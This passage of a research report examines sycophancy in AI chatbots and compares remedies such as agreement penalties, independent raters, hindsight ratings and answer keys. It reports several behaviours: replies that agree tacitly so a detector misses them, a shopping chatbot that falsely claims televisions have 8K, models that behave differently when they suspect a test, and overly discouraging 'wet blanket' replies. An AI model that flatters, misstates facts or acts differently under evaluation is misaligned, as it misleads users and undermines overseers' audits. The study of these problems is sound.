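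Earlier remedies had trouble carrying over to new topics. Papadatos and Freedman describe an attempt to reduce sycophancy by fine-tuning four Flan-PaLM models on survey questions about language research, with answers that ignored the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by 20% on average on similar questions, but not on questions about politics or philosophy. Their own probe did detect sycophancy in political questions it was not trained on. They caution that probes can be brittle, and outsiders can't use the method on a commercial model whose reward model is secret.

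### Replies that fool the detector

Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit a detector's mistakes, because people and models often agree with a claim without saying so. For example, a chatbot can tell a flu patient how many days to take antibiotics without mentioning whether they work against flu.

Suppose a model corrects mistaken users 80% of the time, agrees openly 19% of the time and agrees in this tacit way 1% of the time. Judges score both kinds of agreement 0.5 higher than correction, but the detector catches only open agreement, whose score is then cut by 0.5. With β = 1 and a moving reference, tacit agreement rises to 11% after five rounds and 60% after ten. Open agreement falls to 8% over the same ten rounds, so a developer who relied on the detector would report that sycophancy had more than halved.

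One such detector, the automated grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built, counts omissions and implicit validation as agreement. It matched the majority verdict of three people on 92% of 299 replies. That is accurate enough to compare two models, but using the grader as a reward would be riskier, because repeated training would favour whatever it misses in the remaining 8%. Fresh human labels in every round might catch some of the replies it misses, as fresh comparisons reduced reward-model error in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

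To apply the penalty, developers also need to know when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would train the model to contradict users who are right.

### Judges who do not share the mistake

A developer can instead try to collect judgements that favour agreement less, for example by having someone other than the prompt's author rate the replies. If Shapira and colleagues are right that raters favour replies that repeat the raters' own mistakes, this should help, because an independent rater is only as likely as any member of the public to share the prompt author's misconception.

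Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the reply that agrees with it 75% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 35% of the time. If the prompt writers hold the misconception and also rate the replies, the reward gap in favor of agreement is +1.10. If independent raters do it and 30% of them hold the misconception, agreement wins 47% of comparisons and the gap is −0.12. If 70% of them hold it, the gap is +0.53. Using independent raters should therefore help most with unusual mistakes and least with popular ones, such as the belief that antibiotics cure flu.

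Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. Raters may also choose a supportive reply out of kindness, without sharing the user's belief, and separating raters from users would not remove that motive. A company could even undo the separation by asking its raters to choose as though they had written the request.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose recruiting a more representative group of annotators. They point to Community Alignment, whose annotators leaned against agreement by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves. They also propose checking whether users' claims in a dataset are valid, and reweighting the data so that it does not encourage agreement where correction is needed.

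Reweighting can help when a reward model fails to distinguish valid claims from invalid ones. Suppose 80% of the claims in a dataset are valid, and agreement wins 60% of comparisons on valid claims but only 45% on invalid ones. The reward model then learns from an overall win rate of 57% and gives agreement a bonus of 0.28, even when the user is wrong. With equal numbers of valid and invalid claims, the bonus falls to 0.10. But this also reduces the reward for agreeing with users who are right, for whom the judges' choices imply a bonus of 0.41.

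Reweighting makes the problem worse if the judges prefer agreement with invalid claims. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, so a developer who gave those votes more weight would teach the model more flattery. Reweighting needs good judges as well as a good mix of prompts, and someone has to assess whether each claim is valid.

### Feedback after the consequences

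Advice can be pleasant to receive but bad to follow, so *RLHS* collects ratings after the user has seen what happened. In the main experiments, a chatbot advised shoppers choosing among three products, and only the chatbot could see the products' features. A shopper scored −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

The researchers trained one model on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the shopper learned whether the purchase met the requirement. Language models played the shoppers during training. Then 200 people tried the models, 100 using each.

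| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Users who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The model trained on immediate ratings had learned to exaggerate. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when none did. The other model correctly said that none did. Yet people rated the two models almost equally before they knew the outcome, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have missed the difference.

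Training can use hindsight feedback without waiting for real outcomes. During training, a language model simulated the outcome of each purchase. Because the simulation ignored the chatbot's claims, the chatbot could not improve its rating by raising false hopes, though the simulation could still be wrong. Real outcomes would be more reliable but take much longer to observe, and a company that releases a new model every five hours cannot wait a month to learn whether the advice was good.

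The benefit extended a little beyond shopping. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and training in hindsight lowered it to 0.667. The average score for avoiding made-up content was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training in hindsight. These differences are modest and come from a single course of training, so they do not show what repeated rounds would do.

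Shopping also suits the method unusually well. Hindsight helps when the outcome reveals the mistake, and the buyer soon finds out whether the television has the right resolution. The flu patient will probably recover even after getting the wrong advice, and might rate that advice even higher a week later.

### Questions with an answer key

When a question has a known answer, a program can check the reply and reward it for being right. Shapira and colleagues argue that if this program rewards agreeing with a false claim, the check was badly specified and can be fixed, whereas a reward model that does the same may be accurately reflecting people's preferences.

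An answer key can also shift answers from hedges to corrections, which the agreement penalty could not do. If the developer adds a bonus of 1.5 for correcting the flu patient, one round at β = 1 raises corrections from 50% to 74% and lowers hedges from 45% to 22%. The bonus requires a check that does not count a hedge as a correction.

Requests for advice or opinion rarely have an answer key. The grader by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has separate labels for claims that experts dispute, claims that rest on faith or values, and private experiences that nobody else can verify. A program could check whether antibiotics kill the flu virus, but not whether a user should forgive a friend or whether a reply about a worrying symptom had the right tone.

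Developers also cannot assume that honesty on checkable questions will carry over to questions that can't be checked. OLMo 3's answers agreed with users' opinions more often after reinforcement learning on mainly checkable tasks, although the chat prompts in the same stage may have caused this.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, which need not inherit the biases of human raters. But these sources can have the same bias for other reasons, as the automated rubric for social harmony did.

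### Slowing what accumulates

Restarts, a fixed reference and fresh data all leave Δ unchanged but limit its cumulative effect over the rounds, so they hold back improvement as well as harm. If the judges favour correction by 0.5, ten rounds with a moving reference reduce agreement to 0.2%, but with a fixed reference it stops falling at 13%. Developers therefore have more reason to want these limits the less they trust their judges.

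| Remedy | Main cost | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on agreement | Detecting agreement and knowing when the user is wrong | Best-of-N selection only (Papadatos and Freedman) |
| Raters who did not write the prompt | Conversations of several turns become hard to collect | A conjecture (Shapira and colleagues) |
| Balancing data by validity | Someone must assess every claim | A proposal (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) |
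| Ratings in hindsight | A long wait, or a simulator that may be wrong | One course of training (*RLHS*) |
| Answer keys | Advice and opinion remain uncovered | Many updates against one checker (Rad and colleagues) |
| Restarts | Each version repeats the whole training | Four rounds (Wolf and colleagues) and more (Roe and colleagues) |
| Fresh reference data | Must be a large share of each round's data | Up to twenty rounds, with image models (Wei and colleagues) |

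The evidence from repeated rounds of training is strongest for remedies that slow selection, and there is little for those that would change which answers it favors. One correction to the reward, the length penalty used by Liu and colleagues, did keep working over several rounds, but length is far easier to measure than unwarranted agreement.

A cautious developer would combine an agreement penalty, even an imperfect one, with a fixed reference. The combination limits the damage from both the judges and the detector, but it slows progress on everything else.

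### Sycophancy in current models

Reports on the latest models disagree about whether sycophancy is falling. In its system card (safety document) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy have both "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It rates its more capable Opus and Mythos models as better aligned still. It qualifies the improvement with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. The name suggests replies that are too discouraging, which one would expect if training pushed a model too far from flattery.

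Models often recognise developers' own tests, and this weakness is growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, the model's internal activity indicated that it suspected a test and that the suspicion affected something it did. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changes behaviour, or in which direction.

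An audit could understate how often a model gives in to mistaken users if the model sometimes suspects a test. For example, if a model gave in to 2% of mistaken users when it suspected a test and 10% otherwise, an audit in which it suspected a test 43% of the time would find a rate of 6.6%, while the rate for ordinary users would be 10%.

Outside studies are less encouraging about sycophancy. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) covers research by UNESCO and University College London, which found in November that popular models quickly abandon established facts about the climate when a user pushes back. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, published by the Russian outlet TechInsider, Губайловский describes a Stanford University study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Almost half of them disappeared, on average 16 months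 after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever invent references, but three weaknesses grew, including agreeing with the user.

Google's models also seem to be becoming more factually reliable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on the firm's general index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points more than Google's previous model of that class. Artificial Analysis attributes the gain partly to fewer hallucinations.

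If models now invent less but flatter more, selection is one possible explanation. A reader or a program can check a reference in seconds, so an invented one soon meets resistance, while a user who hears agreement has little reason to check anything. There are other possible explanations, such as access to search engines, which gives a model less need to invent references, while no comparable tool would make it less agreeable.

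Sycophancy can also rise without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Earlier conversation containing personal details also increased it, even when the details were someone else's. A long stretch of impersonal analysis slightly reduced it. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore correct the flu patient less often than the same model did in its developer's tests.
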